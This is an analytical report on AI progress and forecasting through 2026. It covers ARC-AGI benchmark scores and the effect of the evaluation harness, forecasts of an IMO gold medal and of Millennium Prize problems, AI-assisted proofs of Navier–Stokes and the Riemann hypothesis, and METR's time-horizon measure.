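People do well on the puzzles, but their scores depend on who takes the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two human testers scored 97% and 98%. Solim LeGris and colleagues tested more than 1,700 people online in 2024 and found an average score of 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. The higher scores show what a careful solver can do but are a poor guide to how the average person would perform.

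### The December 2024 result

Language models had done badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested an early version of o3 on 100 puzzles it had kept off the internet. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the model scored 75.7% within the public leaderboard's $10,000 spending limit, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. The costs below use a later OpenAI price of $80 per million tokens.

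| | Within the limit | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Tokens per attempt | About 56,000 | About 56,000 |
| Cost per puzzle | About $27 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

o3's attempts were equally long in both runs, so the extra compute went to more attempts rather than longer reasoning. This added 11.8 points, or about 5 for each tenfold increase in compute, which is close to what o1 had gained on the AIME by choosing among more attempts. o3 solved roughly 12 more puzzles at an extra cost of about $453,000, or $38,000 each, compared with the roughly $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people.

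The result impressed people partly because Chollet reported it. He had long argued that larger language models alone would not solve his puzzles, but now wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3". He called the model a genuine breakthrough and said that more compute could not have got GPT-4 to the same scores.

He argued that an ordinary language model retrieves and applies memorised patterns, while o3 combines pieces of what it knows in a new way by searching through many possible chains of reasoning. He could only guess how OpenAI had achieved this, but he thought that a second model probably judged the chains and that o3 depended on examples of reasoning labelled by human experts. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, released a month later, needed neither a second model to judge its reasoning nor examples labelled by experts.

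The comparison with GPT-4o makes the jump look larger than it was, because programs built only for ARC had already done far better than general language models. Brute-force search had scored up to 50% years earlier, and a combination of low-compute entries to ARC Prize's 2024 contest scored 81% on another hidden set. The advance was that the kind of model behind a general-purpose chatbot could now match these specialized programs.

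OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it could not tell how much the training had helped. Developers are meant to use the training puzzles, and the hidden ones follow different rules. But people solve the puzzles without first seeing hundreds of others, and a test of how efficiently a system learns should account for that.

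Chollet did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. Even with high compute, it could not solve about 9% of the public set. He predicted that o3 might score under 30% on the next version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, while a smart person would score more than 95% without practice. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

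### The o3 that OpenAI released, and Cowen's claim

The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 was different from the one ARC Prize had tested. OpenAI had adapted it for chat and products, added image processing, and reduced the compute available for each question. OpenAI had not trained this version directly on ARC puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives scores of 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium one. At the high setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and those were probably the easier ones, so ARC Prize left that run off its leaderboard.

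Both scores were still far above GPT-4o's 5%. But the 87.5% came from a model that OpenAI never sold, run at a cost that few customers would have paid, so it didn't show what customers would be able to use in 2025.

On the day of the release, Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, wrote on his blog Marginal Revolution that he thought o3 was AGI, "seriously". He told readers to ask the model lots of questions and then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He was dismissive of benchmarks and thought people would know AGI when they saw it. He also expected it to change society slowly, because people would need a long time to learn to use it properly.

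Cowen's informal test has an advantage over ARC puzzles because it can cover any subject the questioner knows something about. A model that gives good answers about medieval trade, tax law and heart disease is general in a way that no score on coloured grids can establish. However, the test covers only what fits into a conversation, so he could not use it to judge how o3 would cope with a long project. His claim is defensible on the task reading but false on the expert reading. His point about slow social change is plausible, but it makes the claim harder to check, because a year without visible effects would be consistent with it.

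### How models caught up on ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It keeps the coloured grids, but a puzzle may combine several rules or use shapes as symbols. For instance, a small key in one corner might show that shapes with two holes should turn red. ARC Prize included only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two tries.

The released o3 scored under 3% on the new puzzles, well below the 30% that Chollet had suggested as an upper limit for the December model. People also find the new puzzles harder, but the difference is much smaller for them. o3's fall from 53% on the original puzzles to under 3% on the new ones is good evidence that its skill on the originals was narrower than it had seemed.

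Scores rose quickly after that. In its review of 2025, ARC Prize reported that the best commercial model it had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. A system from the company Poetiq reached 54% by having Gemini 3 Pro revise its answers repeatedly, at about $30 per puzzle. The winner of that year's contest, which limits the hardware entries can use, scored 24% at 20 cents per puzzle.

The leading models caught up with careful human solvers in the summer of 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June, GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. By then ARC-AGI-1 had become useless for comparing the best models, since ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored 98.5% on it.

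Small teams have also caught up. On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, winning the contest's grand prize for the first time. The best system, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. It used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to the team's announcement, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

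### The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of 135 turn-based games instead of puzzles with worked examples. The player sees a grid and can take a few kinds of action, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. In one game, one action turns a bucket and another pours paint, and the player has to discover that the aim is to reproduce a picture in the corner.

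People with no preparation solved every game. The best AI model at the launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports. The scale is deliberately harsh. Each game has several levels, and a completed level receives:

Level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 20 actions to complete a level, a model that needs 40 gets 25% and one that needs 100 gets 4%. ARC Prize planned to stop a model after five times the human number of actions, so under that rule a completed level earns at least 4%. A total below 1% therefore means a model completed very few levels, and probably only early ones, which count for less.

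ARC Prize studied 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find out why the models failed. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game in which Opus 4.7 learned within six moves that one action turned a bucket and another poured paint, but never worked out that it had to line up the bucket before pouring. The models also mistook new games for games from their training data. GPT-5.5 took a game about combinations of keys for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves on that theory.

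In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an article for the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Alberto called this terribly low compared with human scores, but about 20 times the score of GPT-5.5, released three months earlier. He added, half-jokingly, that if the trend continued, models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

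### How the harness changed the scores

GPT-6 Astra's results in September 2026 depended heavily on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize ran both tests itself, but the adapter uses OpenAI's features for managing long conversations.

The two harnesses differ in how much of a model's reasoning carries over between moves. With the Standard harness, Astra loses its reasoning after each move, except for any notes it has written. With the adapter, OpenAI's software keeps the reasoning and condenses older material when the conversation becomes too long. For example, a model that has worked out why a door opened can use that reasoning on later moves with the adapter, but with the Standard harness it can do so only if it wrote the reason down.

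For Astra, this memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". With the Standard harness, it scored 35.2% at the same setting and no more than 62.7% at any setting. On games that Astra solved both with and without the adapter, it used 49% fewer tokens with it, presumably because it did not have to work out the same things again.

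Other models show similar gaps. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives later scores for both set-ups. The second column of scores in the table includes OpenAI's own test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Released (2026) | Standard or earlier official harness | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
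| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness can even change which model ranks first. GPT-6.2 Astra leads when its reasoning is kept, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads when it is not. The harness also affects how fast progress seems. News reports of Astra's launch often compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a rise of 92 points, but those scores come from different set-ups. Comparing scores from the same set-up gives a rise of 55 or 62 points in two months, depending on the set-up, which is still remarkable. Alberto's extrapolation came true within two months on one harness, but on the other the best model was still at 81.2% in early December.

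ARC Prize now publishes scores from both harnesses, which it treats as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares companies' models under identical conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter shows how well a model performs with the tools its developer designed for it.

Chollet objects to software built for the benchmark. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided that ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. The distinction is justified because people who build custom software can supply the understanding that a game is supposed to test. This happened with Claude Opus 4.6, which used a harness that researchers had made by hand and scored 97.1% on a game the researchers knew and 0% on one they did not.

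OpenAI's adapter contains no such knowledge of the games, so the 99.9% is a fair measure of Astra as customers use it. It is arguably also the better comparison with the human testers, who had no scratch pad but could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The Standard score instead measures whether a model's notes contain what it will need later, which matters in jobs where one person hands work over to another.

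### What a high score establishes

Astra's result is strong evidence that AI can work out unfamiliar rules from little experience, the ability Chollet had set out to measure. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it could solve the games, and acknowledged that it had been wrong. The Decoder described a higher standard at the launch, the second-best of ten first-time players, but halving the median number of actions would probably meet that in many cases too.

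It is harder to tell how far the ability extends beyond games of this kind. Developers can't train a model on the hidden games, but they can train it on thousands of similar ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. ARC Prize credited the model's ARC-AGI-3 score to better logical reasoning. But on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the rules of one conventional game before making a move, yet did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

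The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* raises a similar suspicion about the earlier puzzles, arguing that companies had begun to tune their systems to ARC's particular logic. Training a model on many invented rules does make it better at inferring rules, so some of the gain is real. But the score then no longer shows how the model would do on a kind of problem that nobody thought to train it on.

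Very small systems provide the clearest evidence that a good ARC score does not require general ability. One entry to the 2026 contest scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 with a model of only 76 million parameters, about a twentieth of the size of GPT-2. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored close to that a year earlier. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used no neural network. Their program searches for short rules that account for the examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles for $0.000035 each. The released o3 had scored under 3% on a hidden set, but nobody would conclude that the program was closer to AGI than o3.

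These small systems were specialists, whereas Astra also writes software and solves hard mathematics problems. Its ARC score adds to the evidence from those abilities. But the games leave out much of what professionals do. In explaining why it does not claim that Astra is AGI, ARC Prize acknowledges that the games are short, their rules never change, and each has a definite end.

### Whether replacing a solved test is fair

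AI took five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, 15 months to approach 90% on ARC-AGI-2 and under six months to reach 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. After each success, ARC Prize said that the result was impressive but not AGI and announced a harder test. Critics can argue that if a tester can always respond this way, no result will ever count as AGI.

ARC Prize also chooses tasks that are easy for people and hard for current models, so AI scores on a new test start low by design. One could equally collect tasks that are easy for AI and hard for people, such as translating between 50 languages, and conclude that people lack general intelligence. A low score on tasks chosen this way shows that a gap exists, but gives little indication of how much the gap matters.

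ARC Prize's best defence is that it said all this beforehand. When o3 had only just done well on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet wrote that passing the test would not amount to AGI, and ARC-AGI-2 had been in development since 2022. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the benchmark would not be proof of AGI. The underlying standard also stayed the same, because each test used tasks that people could do without training.

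The replacement tests also revealed weaknesses that the earlier ones had missed. If ARC Prize had stopped at ARC-AGI-1, people might have gone on believing that o3 could handle new rules about as well as a person. Results on ARC-AGI-2 showed within months that it couldn't. When models were close to solving ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 showed that they had difficulty exploring and setting their own goals. Adding a test to catch weaknesses that an earlier one missed does not raise the standard for AGI, provided that AGI is still defined the same way.

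On balance, these replacements look like fair corrections to a claim about AGI, but they don't affect a forecast about a particular test. Someone who predicted in early 2024 that an AI would score 85% on ARC-AGI-1 by the end of 2025 was right, regardless of any results on ARC-AGI-2, if the forecast set no limit on cost.

ARC-AGI-4, the next replacement, may be harder to defend. ARC Prize plans to launch it in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether AI can create new ideas, not just apply known ones. Simple inventions, such as a new game with a few coloured counters, would still fit Chollet's 2024 standard, because ordinary people find them easy. But if the test requires original ideas that most people never have, an AI could fail it and still have intelligence as general as an ordinary person's.

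## Forecasts of AI in mathematics: a gold medal by 2025 and what followed

In 2021 and 2022, several groups estimated the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Unlike Musk and Altman, they gave probabilities and had a clear test. Most of them thought a gold medal unlikely, but AI reached the standard in July 2025.

### The contest

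IMO contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems, with full proofs. The problems cover algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics, which is the mathematics of counting and arranging things. Judges mark each solution out of 7, so a perfect score is 42. The third and sixth problems are usually the hardest. ZME Science's *DeepMind AI Matches Top Students in Solving Math Olympiad Problems* reports the mathematician Timothy Gowers as saying that many of the problems have a "magic key", an idea that can make the problem trivial once someone finds it.

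Contestants can win gold without solving every problem. The threshold varies from year to year, and roughly the top twelfth of contestants reach it. In 2024 it was 29 points, and 58 of the 609 contestants won gold. In 2025 it was 35 points, or five complete solutions.

### Forecasts of a gold medal

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who study the risks of AI, were looking for a near-term prediction they disagreed on. They chose whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano, a former contestant, gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano published the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to time limits. An existing challenge also required developers to release the AI publicly beforehand, but Yudkowsky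 would not accept that rule because it could disqualify a capable system just for being unreleased.

Christiano expected the hardest problems to be very difficult for machines, and gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest one in any of the four contests. He thought a gold medal was more likely because luck could help. Four solutions are enough in some years, and he believed software could already solve most geometry problems mechanically. He put the chance of a bronze or silver at about 20%.

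Other people were more optimistic. Christiano guessed that most people working in deep learning would give more than 16%, while most academics in AI would agree with him. A prediction market on the question stood at 58% until one trader bet it down to 40%. The price is only a rough guide to what people believed because a bet would tie up money for years, as the same trader complained.

Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, had also paid professional forecasters in 2021 to predict scores on MATH, a benchmark of problems from school competitions. The best model at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by the middle of 2022 and just over 50% by 2025. Google's Minerva model reached 50% in June 2022, less than a year after the forecast.

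The largest set of forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 people answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how accurate the forecasts were on the first 38 questions with known outcomes. Four of these concerned AI's results on tests, including MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY, which has questions about long texts.

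| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both groups made their largest mistakes about AI in the same direction.

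### Silver, gold and a perfect score

In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in under 20 seconds. AlphaProof solved three others but took up to three days, whereas human contestants have nine hours in total. It solved neither of the combinatorics problems.

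AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. One of the problems it solved was the sixth, the hardest of the year, which only five contestants had solved. Even without a time limit, this would not have counted as a success under Christiano's 4% forecast. To avoid arguments, he had fixed a rule for identifying the hardest problem. Under that rule, the hardest that year was the third problem, because it was combinatorics and the sixth was algebra.

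In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold, with reasoning models that wrote proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI's model had the same time as the contestants and no tools or internet access, according to Alexander Wei, a researcher at the company, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Google DeepMind used a version of its general model Gemini instead of AlphaProof to see how a model not specialised in mathematics would do, according to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025).

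Both models failed on problem 6, which was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025-by-2025 grid while leaving exactly one square bare in every row and column. Christiano's rule selected this problem, so his forecast about the hardest problem was correct that year, although his forecast about gold was wrong.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals revealed little about progress, because the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder. If the exam had included one more difficult problem, the same models might have won silver. That is a good reason not to see July 2025 as a sudden leap, but it is a weak defence of the forecasters, since AI must then have been close to gold even before the contest.

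Several AI systems scored 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in Shanghai in July 2026. In January, the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) had given an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in that year's contest.

### How the forecasts scored

For an event that happened, the Brier score is (*p* − 1)². Christiano's 8% therefore scores 0.92² = 0.846 and Yudkowsky's 16% scores 0.84² = 0.706.

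| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.835 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 |

All four scored much worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% to everything. Yudkowsky won the exchange, but he too had thought gold improbable. If AI had not won gold, he would have scored 0.026 and Christiano 0.006, so relative to Christiano he stood to gain about seven times as much from a gold medal as he would have lost without one.

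Christiano had proposed a different measure in advance. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal a 16% probability and Christiano had given it 8%, so a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky log₂(0.16/0.08), or one "bit" of credit. Without a gold medal, Christiano would earn log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of AI that transforms the world by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

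One event is weak evidence about a forecaster. An event with an 8% chance should happen about one time in 12. Christiano also described his forecast as an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Bad luck is a less convincing explanation given the tournament, whose participants also underestimated three other AI results. Those results aren't independent, because better language models raised all the scores, but this common cause suggests a shared mistake about how fast the models would improve.

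Even this forecast was ambiguous about timing. Early in the exchange, Yudkowsky had talked about whether the capability would exist by the end of 2025, while Christiano's later terms required an AI built before the contest. A system that first reached gold level in November 2025 would have met Yudkowsky's version but not Christiano's. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano called this difference the largest source of confusion. The market eventually resolved to yes, and Christiano agreed.

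### The forecast for unsolved problems

An IMO problem has a known solution that a talented teenager can find in a few hours, whereas research mathematicians work on questions nobody has answered. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven famous open questions, the Millennium Prize Problems, and by the end of 2024 mathematicians had solved only one.

That December, the research project AI Impacts asked researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals when they expected AI to reach various milestones. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the survey. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the respondents' median date for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054.

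The 2023 survey gave 27 years for the same milestone, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The expected date had therefore moved about four years later, even though AlphaProof had won silver and OpenAI had released an early version of o1 in the meantime. Over the same period, respondents brought forward their median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, from 2047 to 2042. It is hard to see how machines could be better at every task 12 years before they solve a problem that a person could solve, so the respondents probably did not base all their dates on a single view of the future.

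The sample may also have been too pessimistic. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) notes that only 10% of those invited replied, and that staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because these companies now publish less. But people who followed AI closely did not forecast much better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd, who has written for years about how soon AGI might arrive, put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

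### The results of autumn 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, including the Erdős conjecture that OpenAI's model disproved in May. AI settled its first Millennium Prize Problem on 8 September, in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Engineers use them to design aircraft, but for about 90 years nobody knew whether they always give sensible answers. A flow that starts smoothly might develop a singularity, a point at which the speed grows without limit in a finite time, which no real fluid can do. OpenAI's system proved that the equations allow this. In its solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches "like spaghetti" and spins ever faster, although its total energy stays finite.

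About 10,000 agents worked on the proof at the same time, all running on an unreleased model. OpenAI's researchers asked some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they don't. They also set easier problems. After nearly 100 agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the researchers moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. The proof was ready about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean and checking it.

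The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on this problem. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, the rate Aschenbrenner uses, thinking through that many would take more than 10,000 years of 40-hour weeks. At $40 per million tokens, the output would cost about $5.2 million, several times the prize money. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

The AI's share of the credit is debatable. The European Mathematical Society, in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), called the solution a milestone but stressed that mathematicians and AI models had worked together. The researchers chose the problem, divided the work and decided which ideas to share. However, the agents found the proof, and the survey question was about finding a proof.

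The second solution came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, a formula closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. It states that all the important points where the function equals zero lie on a single line. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he pointed the search in certain directions, while Claude proposed and developed arguments. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote in a note released with the proof, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*.

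The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, two independent groups of Lean specialists ran it through several checking programs the day after its release and declared "full confidence" in it. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that a team of mathematicians later compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines.

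AI had thus solved two Millennium Prize Problems within 11 weeks, about 28 years before the median date for solving one. Todd's 7% forecast has a Brier score of 0.865, but the median date can't be scored this way because respondents who chose 2054 may still have thought 2026 possible. If Todd had instead forecast that the Clay Mathematics Institute would award the prize, the question would stay open beyond his deadline, because the institute waits at least two years after a solution is published and requires that mathematicians generally accept it.

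### Why mathematics moved faster than expected

Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it, and the program Lean can do the check automatically. Its kernel, a small program within it, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from something already proved. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the kernel could have a bug, but that programmers have written versions of it in several languages and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. If 10,000 agents produce 10,000 arguments and only one is sound, Lean can identify it.

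Checking also lets a system practise on many problems with quick feedback, whereas a medical researcher may have to wait years for a trial of a new treatment. DeepMind trained another model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, and AlphaProof went on to practise on about 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were inaccurate, but AlphaProof could still try to prove the mistranslated statements. It could also invent millions of variations on a hard problem and learn from those.

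The models that won gold in 2025 wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, so formal checking can't fully explain the progress. Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers had probably taught them habits that carried over to proofs. General models can also use any published theorem, while AlphaProof had to prove a result from scratch if Lean's library did not contain it.

Forecasters also made mistakes. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. The fast trend continued. He also assumed there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

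Proof length also looked like a serious limit. Nature reported that AI models at the time could write proofs of three or four pages at most. Thang Luong, a researcher at Google, said models the company was testing internally could already write longer proofs and might soon reach ten pages, but a hundred was not yet possible. A limit on how much a model can write at once matters less when thousands of agents each prove a small part and Lean confirms that the parts fit together.

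### Whether this is general reasoning

*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* argues that once AI could beat people at mathematics, nothing else fundamental would stand in its way. This is plausible, because mathematicians have to plan, notice their mistakes and connect distant ideas, and these skills are useful in most intellectual work. Results at the IMO also support the claim. In 2024 DeepMind needed AlphaProof, a system built for mathematics, but a year later a general-purpose model did better.

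But AI's success in mathematics has not carried over evenly to other work. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, and reviewed them in August. AI was well ahead of the predictions in mathematics but only roughly on track in logistics. Planned Obsolescence had given an 80% chance that AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, but found no clear example. No AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100, which involves negotiating with caterers and keeping track of replies for months. Companies have an incentive to sell such a service, so its absence is some evidence that AI could not yet provide it.

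According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. In February, before the autumn results, Bengio and colleagues reported that experts disagreed about this. They called for more tests in fields such as law and science. Until such tests exist, the proofs count mainly towards the task reading of AGI.

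The proofs don't settle how original the AI's reasoning is either. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said that mathematicians prize problems such as the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. In October, an OpenAI model proved the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford found that this proof used many ideas people had already "toyed with" but had not managed to combine. At first glance, he thought the proof of the full hypothesis was quite different. Most human discoveries also combine existing ideas, so even the October proof would count as creative by ordinary standards.

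Mathematicians also do work that Lean cannot check, such as explaining a result so that others can use it. When Planned Obsolescence suggested in August that AI could now write a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal, several people replied that it could find the proof but not explain it well enough. The Riemann proof had a similar weakness. Every line was correct, but Alpöge admitted in November that he did not yet understand all of its arguments.

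## METR's time horizons and the AI 2027 scenario

A forecast that AI will win an Olympiad gold medal is hard to check before the deadline, because AI either wins one or doesn't. In March 2025, METR proposed a measure called the time horizon, which rises from model to model and which forecasters can check against a trend every few months. The scenario *AI 2027*, published a few weeks later, used this trend to forecast when AI would automate coding and then AI research.

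### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put together 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and began by timing people on them. Sixty-six are single steps that take people 30 seconds or less, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Among the longer tasks, fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

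Skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts at the tasks. METR rates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. One slow person affects this less than the ordinary average would be affected. For example, for times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

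METR then ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

Chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

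Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, its curve predicts a 23% chance of success on a four-hour task. The predicted chance reaches 99% only for tasks of about 17 seconds or less. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

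The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and on many individual tasks a model always succeeds or always fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose estimated horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures a task by how long it takes people, and models usually finish several times faster. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems doesn't count as completing a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could have divided the problems among themselves.

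### Seven months or four

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, or about every seven months, from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for o3. Newer models were better at recovering from mistakes, the skill that Aschenbrenner's argument about long reasoning depended on. In a sample of failed attempts, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 cases, and o1 did so in two of 32. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failures.

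There were already signs of a faster trend. The o3 model was well above the long-run line, and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. A forecaster in spring 2025 could therefore choose between a slow rate based on six years of data and a fast one based on little more than a year. In July, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentioned a possible doubling every four months in 2024.

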